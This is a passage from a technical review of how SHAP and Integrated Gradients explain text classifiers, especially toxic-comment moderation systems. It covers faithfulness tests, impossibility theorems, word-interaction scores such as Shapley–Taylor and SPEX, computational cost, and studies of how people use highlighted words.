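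The same study changed how the test hides words. Kernel SHAP's comprehensiveness was 0.658 when the test deleted them and 0.584 when it replaced them with mask tokens, but the methods based on combinations beat simpler masking both times. In the Barcelona thesis, the test used padding tokens, whereas the SHAP library normally uses mask tokens, and SHAP still did better than Integrated Gradients. A stricter check would use several replacements, including plausible words, to see whether the order of the two methods ever changes.

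### Retraining and other alternatives

Half-masked sentences differ from the texts the classifier was trained on, so its predicted probability may fall because it lost important evidence or merely because the text is strange. One remedy is to retrain the classifier on masked texts. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images in 2019. They removed the features that a method ranked highest from every image in the dataset, trained a new model, and compared its loss of accuracy with the loss from removing features at random.

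Redundant words can also make a correct explanation look wrong after retraining. Suppose toxic comments often contain both "idiot" and "moron", and an explanation correctly ranks "idiot" first. A classifier retrained with "idiot" masked can learn to rely on "moron" and lose little accuracy. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen et al., 2022) therefore masks only some of the top tokens at a time, then retrains the classifier and recalculates the explanations before masking more. Once "idiot" is masked, "moron" should move to the top and be masked in a later round.

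One study tested four measures of importance, including Integrated Gradients, on eight datasets with RoBERTa and an LSTM. The best measure depended on both the model and the task, and Integrated Gradients wasn't reliably better than simpler uses of gradients. The study didn't test SHAP, so it doesn't show how SHAP compares with Integrated Gradients.

Computing time is one likely obstacle to including SHAP. Retraining requires explanations for the whole training set. With 20,000 comments, as in the toxic-comment study, and 500 evaluations per comment, SHAP would need 10 million runs of the classifier in every round.

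Retraining also produces a new classifier to explain and test in each round, so the result measures how useful a method is for a type of model on a dataset, not how accurately it explains a classifier already deployed. The masks can also reveal the label. If a method hides insults in toxic comments and scattered neutral words in harmless ones, the retrained classifier can learn to treat "you [mask]" as a sign of toxicity. Accuracy then stays high even though the method found the right words.

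In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) train the classifier on randomly masked texts from the start, so that masked inputs are no longer unusual and deletion tests need no retraining. This works for people building a classifier, but not for anyone who has to explain an existing one.

Other tests change something inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested 116 internal features of a language model, which are patterns of activity extracted by a separate network. The researchers strengthened each feature and checked whether those with larger attributions had larger effects. For a small neural classifier built on these features, the correlation was 0.279 for SHAP and 0.278 for Integrated Gradients. For a linear classifier it was 0.256 for both, as expected, because the two methods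 give the same attributions when effects simply add up. Neither method reliably predicted the direction of an effect. The near tie fits the idea that SHAP's lead elsewhere may come from the use of deletion tests, but this study tested internal features rather than words, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by adding a known signal to the training data, as *XAI-Units* (2025) does with a trigger in text. They then know which tokens should get high scores.

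### Each method fits a different neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives a general reason why the better method depends on the test. It shows that eight explanation methods, including Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler one, usually linear. The methods differ in which inputs they fit the simpler model to and how they measure the fit.

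Kernel SHAP's regression fits the scores of masked texts. Integrated Gradients fits gradients along the path from the baseline to the input. To see this, look for the single set of slopes *w* that comes closest to the classifier's gradients on that path:

$$\min_w\int_0^1\bigl\|\nabla F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)-w\bigr\|^2\,d\alpha$$

The mean of a set of numbers has the smallest average squared distance from them, so the best *w* is the average gradient. Multiplying it by how far each input moves gives the Integrated Gradients scores.

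For the two-token classifier above, each method's linear approximation is more accurate on the inputs, and by the error measure, that the method uses. SHAP's approximation is 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, and that of Integrated Gradients is 4*x*₁ + 3*x*₂. Both give the right score for the full text and the fully masked one. The true score is 1 with only the first token visible and 2 with only the second. SHAP's approximation gives 3 and 4, a total squared error of 8, while that of Integrated Gradients gives 4 and 3, an error of 10. Along the path that Integrated Gradients uses, its approximation is closer to the classifier's gradients, with an average squared error of about 12.9, compared with 14.9 for SHAP.

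Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If the simple model can't match the classifier everywhere, any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood will fit badly in some other neighbourhood, so no method can be the most faithful in all of them.

Some neighbourhoods can still matter more than others under the theorem, and a method may not do well in any useful one. A moderator who wants to delete words cares about texts with words missing, and mixtures of half-strength embeddings never reach a moderation system. SHAP's neighbourhood is therefore more relevant to that user, although a method that uses likely edits instead of random masks would be the best guide. The theorem also matters little in practice where the classifier is nearly linear. If the words' effects on the logit almost add up, both methods will give almost the same scores.

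### What a complete attribution can fail to reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as both SHAP and Integrated Gradients do, can be no better than guessing when used to answer some simple questions about a model.

Suppose a model has one input, *x*, which moves from a baseline of 0 to a value of 1. In one such model, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1. In another, it rises from 0 to 1.2 at *x* = 0.9, then falls to 1 at *x* = 1. Because of completeness, both methods give *x* an attribution of 1 in both models. But if the slopes continue past *x* = 1, raising *x* slightly would raise the score in the first model and lower it in the second. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which model it came from.

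The theorem applies to any rule that uses the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls near the input. The rule's worst-case chance of being right when the score rises and its worst-case chance of being right when the score falls add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves. Linearity extends the argument to several inputs, because one can add a bend to the model for one input without changing the credit for the others.

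Several conditions limit the result:

- The user sees the attributions but can't run the model again.
- The question is about behaviour close to the input, not about the difference from the baseline.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include such bends. Neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't.

At first sight, the second condition makes the theorem irrelevant to text, since nobody can raise "damn" by 1%. But a similar problem arises with whole words. Suppose a comment has two insults, its score is 0 with both masked and 1 with both visible, and each insult has a Shapley value of 1/2. Three different classifiers fit this description:

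| How the classifier works | Score with one insult | Effect of removing one insult |
|---|---|---|
| Each insult adds half a point | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Either insult is enough | 1 | 0 |
| Both insults are necessary | 0 | −1 |

If the classifiers are also smooth functions with no variable raised to a power above one, Integrated Gradients gives the same halves. So the attribution is consistent with any effect of removing a word, from no change to the loss of the whole score, even though this is the question SHAP suits best.

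The theorem shows that an explanation method can fail in the worst case, but training doesn't pick classifiers to defeat the method. On the BERT classifiers in the 2025 attention study, removing the words that SHAP ranked highest had about three times the effect of removing random words for short reviews, and eight times the effect for news. Sun and colleagues also found both methods more comprehensive than random choice. On trained classifiers, then, the scores do carry information about which words matter on average, which is consistent with the theorem.

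Averages can't provide a guarantee about one particular comment, which is what a moderator or an author appealing a decision needs. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question and then querying the model directly. In the example with two insults, masking one of them and running the classifier once more distinguishes all three cases. An attribution is still useful for choosing which words to mask, especially in a long comment, but the extra run answers the question whichever method is used to choose them.

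## Does either method find distant evidence, and what do interaction scores add?

Neither the Shapley formula nor the Integrated Gradients formula includes the distance between words. Distance can affect the scores only if it affects the classifier.

Token scores also can't show whether the classifier used distant words together. Take a comment of 20 tokens and three classifiers, each with a logit of 0 for the fully masked comment and 2 for the full one:

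- The additive classifier adds 0.1 for every visible token.
- The neighbour classifier adds 0.2 if tokens 1 and 2 are both visible, 0.2 if tokens 3 and 4 are both visible, and so on.
- The distant-pair classifier adds 0.2 if tokens 1 and 11 are both visible, 0.2 if tokens 2 and 12 are both visible, and so on.

SHAP gives every token 0.1 in all three classifiers, because the two tokens in each pair share its 0.2 equally. Integrated Gradients does the same if the network computes each pair as a product of two inputs. Only the distant-pair classifier has a long-range dependence, so inferring long-range context from the even spread of credit, as Dhara and Sheth did for long comments, would be wrong for the other two.

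What separates the three classifiers is whether hiding one word changes the effect of another. For tokens *i* and *j* in an otherwise complete text, the change is

$$\Delta_{ij}=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})-v(N\setminus\{j\})+v(N\setminus\{i,j\})$$

For tokens 1 and 11, the three classifiers give these logits:

| Classifier | Full text | Without 1 | Without 11 | Without both | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
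| Additive | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Neighbour | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Distant-pair | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

This takes four runs of the classifier and no explanation method. For the sentence about council meetings, one would run the classifier on the full sentence, then with "Nobody" masked, then with "liar" masked, and then with both masked.

Whether two words interact can depend on whether the scores are logits or probabilities. If two insults each add 2 to a logit of 0, they don't interact on the logit scale. On the probability scale, their interaction is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28, however far apart they are. A distant interaction in the probabilities may mean only that one insult had already raised the probability most of the way to 1.

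### Verbs and their distant subjects

Three studies tested explanation methods on tasks where the researchers knew which tokens mattered. All three included Integrated Gradients but none included SHAP, so the closest comparisons are between Integrated Gradients and other methods that, like SHAP, hide words.

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) trained four kinds of recurrent network, including an LSTM, to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb would be singular or plural. After "the children in the green house who broke the big telescope", the verb must be plural because it agrees with "children", not the nearer "telescope". If "said that" replaces "who broke", the next verb agrees with "telescope" instead. The effect of "children" on the answer therefore depends on words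 several places away.

The test counted a hit when a method gave its highest score to the subject. It used about 1.4 million Wikipedia sentences for which the networks had predicted correctly.

In a second test, Poerner and colleagues shuffled the sentences of newsgroup posts and joined them ten at a time. A hit here meant that the top word came from a post on the topic the network had predicted. This tests whether a method can locate evidence in a mixed document, but one telling word can be enough. The table gives the percentage of hits, as a range over the four kinds of network:

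| Method | Mixed newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, on logits | 60–81 | 78–90 |
| Hiding one word at a time | 60–78 | 85–91 |
| DeepLIFT | 78–84 | 85–91 |
| LIMSSE | 83–87 | 62–67 |
| Always the word before the verb | – | 66–67 |
| A random word | 19–22 | 27 |

LIMSSE is a variant of LIME that fits its regression to passages of one to six consecutive words. It did best on the mixed posts, but on verbs it was no better than always choosing the last word. Poerner and colleagues had expected this, because LIMSSE can't detect a dependency longer than its passages. SHAP doesn't have that limit, since a coalition can contain any words of the text. Masking doesn't in itself stop a method from finding distant evidence, since hiding one word at a time found the subject about as often as Integrated Gradients did, and more often on the LSTM network (86% against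 78%).

In two thirds of the sentences, however, the subject stood directly before the verb. Even if Integrated Gradients ranked the subject first in all of those, it must also have done so in at least 70% of the remaining sentences on the GRU network, but the minimum for the LSTM is only 35%. These averages count a subject two words away the same as one twenty words away, so they don't show how accuracy changes with distance.

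How Poerner and colleagues combined embedding dimensions mattered more than whether they used gradients or masking. When they used norms instead of sums, the hit rate of Integrated Gradients on logits fell to between 51% and 69%, about the same as always picking the last word.

### Planted pairs

Bastings and colleagues, whose single planted tokens showed how much the baseline matters, also planted pairs. In the "context" version, a marker token determined the label only if a second special token appeared in the same text. In the "order" version, the label depended on which of two tokens came first. The tokens stood at random positions, at most 50 tokens apart. The table shows what percentage of the planted tokens each method ranked in its top two for BERT, with context first and order second:

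| Method | Short reviews | Long reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline, logits | 58, 71 | 62, 61 | 50, 47 |
| LIME, unknown-word token, 3,000 samples | 88, 77 | 77, 71 | 59, 78 |
| Norm of the plain gradient | 99, 100 | 87, 96 | 99, 100 |

A method that always found one token of the pair and missed the other would score 50%. Integrated Gradients' results on Wikipedia comments are consistent with that. A reader who saw only one of the two tokens would mistake a rule about a pair for one about a single word.

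LIME beat Integrated Gradients in all six tests, even though this setting of Integrated Gradients was the best or tied for best in each. Kernel SHAP samples masked texts much as LIME does, so it might also do well here. The plain gradient, which uses no path from a baseline, did best of all, so sensitivity to context does not depend on averaging gradients along a path, at least on these BERT models.

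For an LSTM on Wikipedia comments, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline found 95% of the planted tokens in both versions, while LIME found 85% and 66%. The plain gradient norm, which was nearly perfect on BERT, found slightly more than half.

These figures average over all gaps of up to 50 tokens. The long reviews are about ten times as long as the short ones. LIME did worse on the long reviews in both versions, while Integrated Gradients did slightly better in one and clearly worse in the other. But a longer text also contains more words that can outrank the planted ones, so even a consistent decline might not be caused by distance.

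### Networks with hand-set weights

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of small networks by hand instead of training them, so he knew exactly how they worked. One task was to decide whether a string of the letters a to d contains a before b, b before c, c before d or d before c, with any number of letters in between. Two networks answered correctly for every string, one by counting letters and the other by moving between a fixed set of states.

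To test an explanation method, Hao repeatedly deleted the letter with the highest score and recalculated the scores, until the string no longer contained any of the four patterns. Perfect choices would have removed 42.7% of the letters on average, and random choices removed 96.1%.

| Method | Counting network | State network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Hiding one letter at a time | 61.8% | 52.6% |

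Integrated Gradients was nearly perfect on one network and nearly random on the other. The two networks agree on all real strings but respond differently to the half-strength letters along the path. A user who has only a trained classifier doesn't know which of the two it resembles, and Hao makes the same point about his results.

Hao didn't test SHAP, but his description is enough to work out SHAP's scores for the string "acb", assuming SHAP explains the yes-or-no answer. The string qualifies because a comes before b, and c is irrelevant. If SHAP deletes hidden letters, a and b get 1/2 each and c gets 0 on both networks. If SHAP replaces hidden letters with a vector of zeros, the counting network gives the same result. But the state network returns to its starting state when it reads a zero vector, so it loses everything before that vector. It then outputs yes only if all three letters are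 visible, and SHAP gives each of them 1/3, including c. Whether SHAP singles out the distant pair therefore depends on how it hides letters.

In another of Hao's tasks, a network predicts the next closing bracket, which depends on the last bracket still open, possibly far back in the string. Integrated Gradients gave every symbol a score of zero. By completeness, an exact calculation cannot give all zeros when the answer's score differs from its score at the baseline. Hao attributes the zeros to saturation, and the numerical sum probably missed a sudden jump very close to the baseline. The standard completeness check would have revealed the error. Trained networks may change less abruptly than these.

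### Integrated Hessians

Another way to look for joint effects is to score pairs of words alongside single words. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, do this by applying Integrated Gradients to its own output. The score of "good" depends on whether "not" is present, so Integrated Gradients can in turn divide that score between "good" and "not". They call the method Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. In the notation of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, the total for a pair is

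$$\mathrm{IH}_{ij}=2(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The second derivative measures how fast the gradient for one input changes as the other input changes. Each word has many embedding dimensions, so the interaction score for two words is the sum of the results for every pair of dimensions, one from each word.

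"Not good" again illustrates the general case, with the function *g*(1 − 2*n*). Its second derivative with respect to *g* and *n* is −2 everywhere, and αβ averages 1/4. The pair therefore gets 2 × (−2) × 1/4 = −1.

The single scores come from applying Integrated Gradients twice. The first application gives "good" a score of *g* − *gn* and "not" a score of −*gn*. The second divides each of these scores between the two words. It assigns 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 of the "good" score to "good" itself, and −1/2 of the "not" score to "not" itself. The remaining −1/2 from each score add up to the pair's score of −1. The three final scores sum to −1, the score of the phrase.

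### The Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, use masked scores instead of derivatives. If the explanation stops at pairs, a single token gets only the change it makes to the fully masked text, *v*({*i*}) − *v*(∅). A pair gets

$$I_{ij}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

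The numerator is the same four-run comparison as before, repeated for every context *T* that contains neither token. The formula is equivalent to revealing all the tokens in random order and making the comparison just before the first of the pair appears.

"Not good" has only two tokens, so *T* must be empty and the factor in front is 2/2 = 1. The pair's interaction score therefore equals its Möbius effect, −2.

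| Part | Integrated Hessians | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1/2 | 1 |
| "not" | −1/2 | 0 |
| "not" with "good" | −1 | −2 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

Shapley–Taylor correctly gives "not" a score of 0, because the word changes nothing on its own. Integrated Hessians leaves half of the joint effect in the single scores. In the distant-pair classifier, it would give each pair 0.1 and each token 0.05, while Shapley–Taylor would give each pair 0.2 and each token 0. Both would show that tokens 1 and 11 act together, but Integrated Hessians' single scores would also suggest separate effects that don't exist.

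If three tokens act together, a method limited to pairs has to divide their effect among pairs. For "piece of work", which adds 3 points only when complete, Shapley–Taylor gives each of the three pairs 1 point. An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, gives each pair 1.5, for a total of 4.5 points instead of 3. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that it can also miss interactions completely. If a classifier flags comments containing at least two of three insults, the older index gives every pair 0, because two insults reinforce each other when the third is hidden but make each other redundant when it is visible, and these effects cancel. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3.

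Shapley–Taylor avoids the cancellation by giving more weight to contexts with few visible words. In a 20-token comment, 10% of a pair's score comes from the text with all other tokens masked, and only about 0.5% from the text with all other tokens visible. The single-word scores come entirely from texts in which one word is visible and the other 19 tokens are masked. Many of these inputs are off-distribution. The single comparison Δ is more relevant for a moderator who wants to know what happens in the actual comment.

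### What pair scores can reveal

Pair scores are most useful when opposing effects cancel out in the token scores. Janizek and colleagues use a network that gives a high score when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 when both or neither are on. The simplest smooth function with this behaviour is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂. When both inputs are on, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each input 0, while Integrated Hessians gives each input 1/2 and the pair −1. If the inputs were two words at opposite ends of a comment, their token scores would make them look irrelevant.

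In a more realistic case, Janizek and colleagues explained two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence and had mostly negative interactions, including those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". These interaction scores help explain why only DistilBERT handled the negation correctly.

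Words can interact without modifying each other's meaning. When several negative adjectives described the same film, they had positive interactions with one another because each additional one mattered less. The same effect appeared in the calculation with two insults, and it can occur however far apart the words are.

Dhamdhere and colleagues examined a hundred test examples with a convolutional sentiment classifier and picked out interesting pairs. In one review that begins with "A crisp", the interaction between those two words made up 48% of the total change in score, though "A" had almost no effect by itself. The classifier had apparently learned to give more weight to praise at the start of a review. They also applied the index to a system that answers questions about a paragraph. There they found an interaction between "percentage" in a question and "percent" in the paragraph, a link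 between separate parts of a text that token scores can't express. Both papers chose these examples by hand, and most of the pairs from reviews are adjacent or nearly adjacent. The examples show what pair scores can express, but not how often classifiers depend on distant words.

### Phrases

Integrated Directional Gradients, a 2021 method that Ballestero Ribó examined in his thesis on hate speech, scores groups of tokens, such as the phrases in a sentence. It follows the same path as Integrated Gradients but measures the slope in the direction that moves only the group's tokens. Before scaling, a group's score is the sum of its tokens' Integrated Gradients scores.

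The method therefore takes little compute, because the gradients from one ordinary run are enough to score every phrase. But a phrase can get a high score without any interaction. If "stupid" and "clown" each add 2 to the logit regardless of the other, "stupid clown" gets 4 before scaling, the same score it would get if the logit rose by 4 only when both words were present. The score can help readers who prefer to read phrases, but it isn't evidence that the words in a phrase depend on one another. It is also poor at finding links across a long text, because most phrases are runs of neighbouring words.

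### Long inputs

A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, too many to score one by one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, developed a method that can handle more than 1,000 features by assuming that only a few groups matter. It uses the Fourier transform of the masked scores:

$$v(m)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}\hat v(S)\,(-1)^{\sum_{i\in S}m_i}$$

Each *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if token *i* is visible and 0 if it is hidden, so a group's term changes sign whenever one of its tokens is hidden or revealed. For "not good", the coefficient is 1/2 for "not", −1/2 for the pair, and 0 for the other two groups. The two nonzero coefficients are enough to reproduce all four masked scores. With only "good" visible, the pair's term becomes 1/2, and the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

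SPEX also assumes that almost all the terms of a long text are close to zero. It fixes its masks in advance, using patterns from channel coding, the theory of sending messages reliably over noisy lines. It then works out the few large terms from the resulting scores, much as a receiver reconstructs a message, without testing each group of words separately.

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with other methods on sentiment and on two sets of reading questions, DROP and HotpotQA. They report that it was significantly better at faithfulness, removing important features and recovering interactions. They also acknowledge that it may still need too many runs when each run is slow or expensive, and that it can fail if many groups matter. A probability may therefore be a poor target, since the sigmoid creates small interactions among words whose effects just add up on the logit.

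*ProxySPEX* (2025) achieves similar faithfulness with a tenth of the calls to the language model, according to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026). It trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the model's scores on masked inputs, then looks for interactions in the trees. It also uses the hierarchical structure of interactions, in which smaller groups within an important large group usually matter too. A distant link that exists only as a large group, with no smaller effects, would be harder to find this way.

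HotpotQA is a harder test of distant evidence than verb agreement, because its questions require facts from separate documents. One document might name a film's director, and another might give the director's birthplace. To evaluate SPEX, researchers compared the words in its interactions with the supporting facts that people had marked. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* criticises this check because the annotations are a flat list of words. A match shows that SPEX selected words from the right facts, but not that it grouped them correctly. A method that scored the director's name and the birthplace separately could match the same list.

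*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) also uses interaction scores, but to study language models themselves. Any such study of distance has to separate its effect from that of grammar, since neighbouring words are more likely to belong to the same phrase. A strong interaction between "big" and "telescope" could come from their closeness or their grammatical link. Comparing word pairs the same distance apart, some grammatically linked and some not, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

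### What it costs

Pair scores take far more computation than token scores. The table counts runs of the classifier, assuming that software reuses scores wherever it can:

| Calculation | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token scores: SHAP, 100 sampled orders | about 1,900 | about 19,900 |
| One pair, other words visible | 4 | 4 |
| Every pair, other words visible | 211 | 20,101 |
| Shapley–Taylor pairs, 100 sampled orders | about 21,000 | about 2 million |
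| Shapley–Taylor pairs, exact | 1,048,576 | about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup> |

Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives instead of masked texts. With 300 points on the path and 200 tokens, it needs one derivative calculation per token at each point, or 60,000 in all, compared with 300 gradient calculations for Integrated Gradients. Graphics processors can do many of these calculations in parallel. Janizek and colleagues found their method slower than others when there were few features but faster when there were many. For 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, they estimated that even a sampled version of the older Shapley interaction index would take about 1,000 hours.

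Integrated Hessians would find no interactions in a network built from ReLU units, because such a network is piecewise linear and its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a similar smooth curve before explaining the network, which requires no retraining. BERT and RoBERTa already use a smooth function instead of ReLU.

Interaction scores are also harder to read. A 20-token comment has 190 pair scores and a 200-token comment has 19,900, and colouring individual words can't display them. SPEX returns only the strongest interactions, but Kang and colleagues still list the question of how much people can understand from them as a limitation.

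The four-run comparison is often enough to test a particular suspicion. Suppose a moderation service flags a long comment, and SHAP gives high scores to "gay" and to "disgusting", which appears thirty words later. The service may penalise the word "gay" everywhere, or it may react to the two words together. The token scores can be the same in both cases. If masking "disgusting" leaves the effect of "gay" unchanged, a bias against the word itself is the likelier explanation. An outside auditor can also run this check.

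If no particular pair of tokens is suspected of interacting, one can limit the test to pairs among the highest-scoring tokens. Testing all 45 pairs among ten tokens takes 56 model runs. Dhamdhere and colleagues did something similar, using Integrated Gradients to choose a small set of words before calculating Shapley–Taylor scores. The shortcut works if the interacting words also have high individual scores, but it would miss "good" in "not good", which has a score of 0.

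## Are a few highlighted words more useful to people than many?

Highlighting only a few words can leave out too much for people to predict what a classifier will do, but highlighting more doesn't reliably help. Most experiments with readers used only one of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, or neither, so the evidence on whether sparse or distributed attributions are more useful is indirect.

### One comment, two classifiers

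Suppose a moderation service flags the comment "Funny how your people always turn up when there is free money". It contains no insult, and a reader has to put several words together to see what it insinuates.

Take two invented classifiers that each give this comment a logit of 3, compared with −2 when every word is masked. In both, each word adds a fixed amount, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the same scores if they start from the same masked text. The first classifier relies mostly on two words, and the second uses a little of everything:

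| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "people" | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| "your" | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| "money" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The other nine words together | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Share of the total outside the top three | 14% | 56% |
| Logit without the top three | −1.3 | 0.8 |

A display of the top three words shows "people", "your" and "money" for both classifiers. Those words are enough to explain the first classifier's decision, and masking them makes the comment pass. The second classifier still flags the comment when they are masked. None of the nine words left out of the display adds more than 0.5, but together they add more than the three shown. An author who rewrote those three words and reposted the comment would be puzzled to see it flagged again.

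Showing a single word would be misleading even for the first classifier. A moderator who saw only "people" would probably conclude that the comment was flagged only because of that word, but the classifier still flags the comment when the word is masked, with a logit of 0.6.

The full map of the second classifier's scores colours all twelve words, and the highest-scoring word has only 18% of the total. The map shows the classifier accurately, but it doesn't give a moderator a main reason to pass on to the author.

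### Guessing and changing the decision

In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), people read excerpts that a model had selected from film reviews and guessed which label the model had given. With 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for random words. The difference is small, so the safest conclusion is that the short excerpts were no better than random ones. Longer excerpts helped more, and the gain began to level off at about 40% of the text. A moderator normally sees the whole comment with some words highlighted, so a short highlight should do less harm than a short excerpt.

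Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested highlights on full texts in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. They recruited 173 people, about 25 per group, to work with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants guessed the classifier's label, then had three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident, without changing the experience the review described. They saw highlights while editing in 20 practice rounds, but not in the 10 test rounds mixed in with them.

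The table gives the results for BERT. Changed labels are the share of reviews where the edits reversed the classifier's decision:

| Shown in practice | Correct guesses | Labels changed in practice | Labels changed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simpler model | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
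| The same weights and a list of 40 typical words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved the guesses. Integrated Gradients helped people change labels in the practice rounds, when they could see the highlights, but the benefit disappeared in the test. The practice rounds are closer to a moderator's work, since a moderator would have the highlights on screen.

LIME, which hides words as Kernel SHAP does, didn't help even during practice. This is only weak evidence about SHAP, which the study didn't test. Arora and colleagues also didn't vary the number of highlighted words, so the results can't show whether Integrated Gradients helped by spreading credit more widely.

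People followed the highlights whether or not they helped. They made 57% of their first deletions in the top fifth of highlighted words with LIME and 48% with Integrated Gradients, but editing the words LIME highlighted lowered the classifier's confidence less. A short, clear highlight can therefore lead people to edit the wrong words.

The most useful aid was a list of 20 typical words for each class, taken from a simple model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT. The list described the classifier's overall behavior rather than a single decision. For someone who has to learn how a moderation system works, such a list may be more useful than highlights on individual comments, however many words they cover.

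### Whole sentences instead of scattered words

In *More Than Words* (2021), Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues compared highlighted words with highlighted sentences. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, or whether Wikipedia articles were promotional or neutral. Each person judged a set of 50 texts, and there were 43 sets of reviews and 39 sets of articles. One group saw no highlights, one saw 10% of each text highlighted as words, and one saw 10% highlighted as sentences.

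| Highlights | Correct on film reviews | Correct on Wikipedia articles | Average time for 50 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% | 38 minutes |
| Words | 80% | 61% | 52 minutes |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 34 minutes |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences work significantly better than words, but after correction for multiple comparisons, their tests showed no significant difference in accuracy for either kind of text. The tests also treat all the judgements as independent, although each person made 50 of them, which further weakens the evidence. The times varied widely between people, so the 18 minutes saved on articles are uncertain too.

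Participants judged film reviews less accurately with either kind of highlight than with none. The task was easy without help, and highlights may have drawn attention away from the rest of the review. Participants were judging the texts, not predicting the classifier's output, so this is a test of whether highlights help moderators make their own decisions.

The experiment also compares scattered highlights with continuous ones, rather than a few highlighted words with many. The articles average about 2,600 words, so highlighting 10% marks about 260 words. It wouldn't be surprising if people found that many scattered words hard to use.

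Either method can score a sentence by adding up the scores of its tokens, which preserves completeness. SHAP can also hide whole sentences instead of tokens, which takes far fewer runs of the classifier. A ten-sentence film review has 1,024 coalitions, few enough for an exact calculation.

Highlighting whole sentences is less precise than highlighting words. Zafar and colleagues removed text from film reviews in order of importance until BERT changed its label. With SHAP, this took 15% of the text when they removed tokens and 61% when they removed sentences that SHAP had scored directly. With Integrated Gradients, it took 39% for tokens and 78% for sentences. A sentence with one decisive word also contains many that don't matter, and opposite effects within a sentence can cancel out.

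Sentence scores may also be more stable than token scores when the classifier is retrained. For two copies of BERT trained from different starting points, the top quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of film reviews, while the top quarter of tokens never was. But a quarter of ten sentences is only two or three items, which are easier to match than dozens of tokens. On Wikipedia articles, the top tokens were more stable than the top sentences.

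Many online comments have only one or two sentences, so highlighting one sentence may highlight the whole comment. For moderation, sentence scores are useful mainly for long posts.

### What readers make of the colours

Software often shows attributions as a heatmap, where a darker colour means a higher score. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read such maps correctly. In the study, 50 people saw 150 short English review sentences and rated how important one word in each was to the model, from 1 to 7. The colours were random, to separate how people read a map from the quality of the explanation. Another 25 people rated German sentences with random colours, and 60 rated English sentences with Integrated Gradients scores.

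Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings in the first study, but word length affected them in all three. In the first, people rated longer words as more important than shorter ones with the same colour, up to about eight letters. They also gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings, probably because they mixed their own view of the sentence with the model's output.

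Some of these effects could make a distributed attribution harder to read. In both studies with random colours, people gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences. In the two English studies, a word's rank within the sentence also affected its rating, which suggests that people compare colours with one another instead of reading each on a fixed scale. Some participants also treated very pale words as if they had no colour. If moderators read the second classifier's map this way, they may overlook the pale words that together hold over half the credit.

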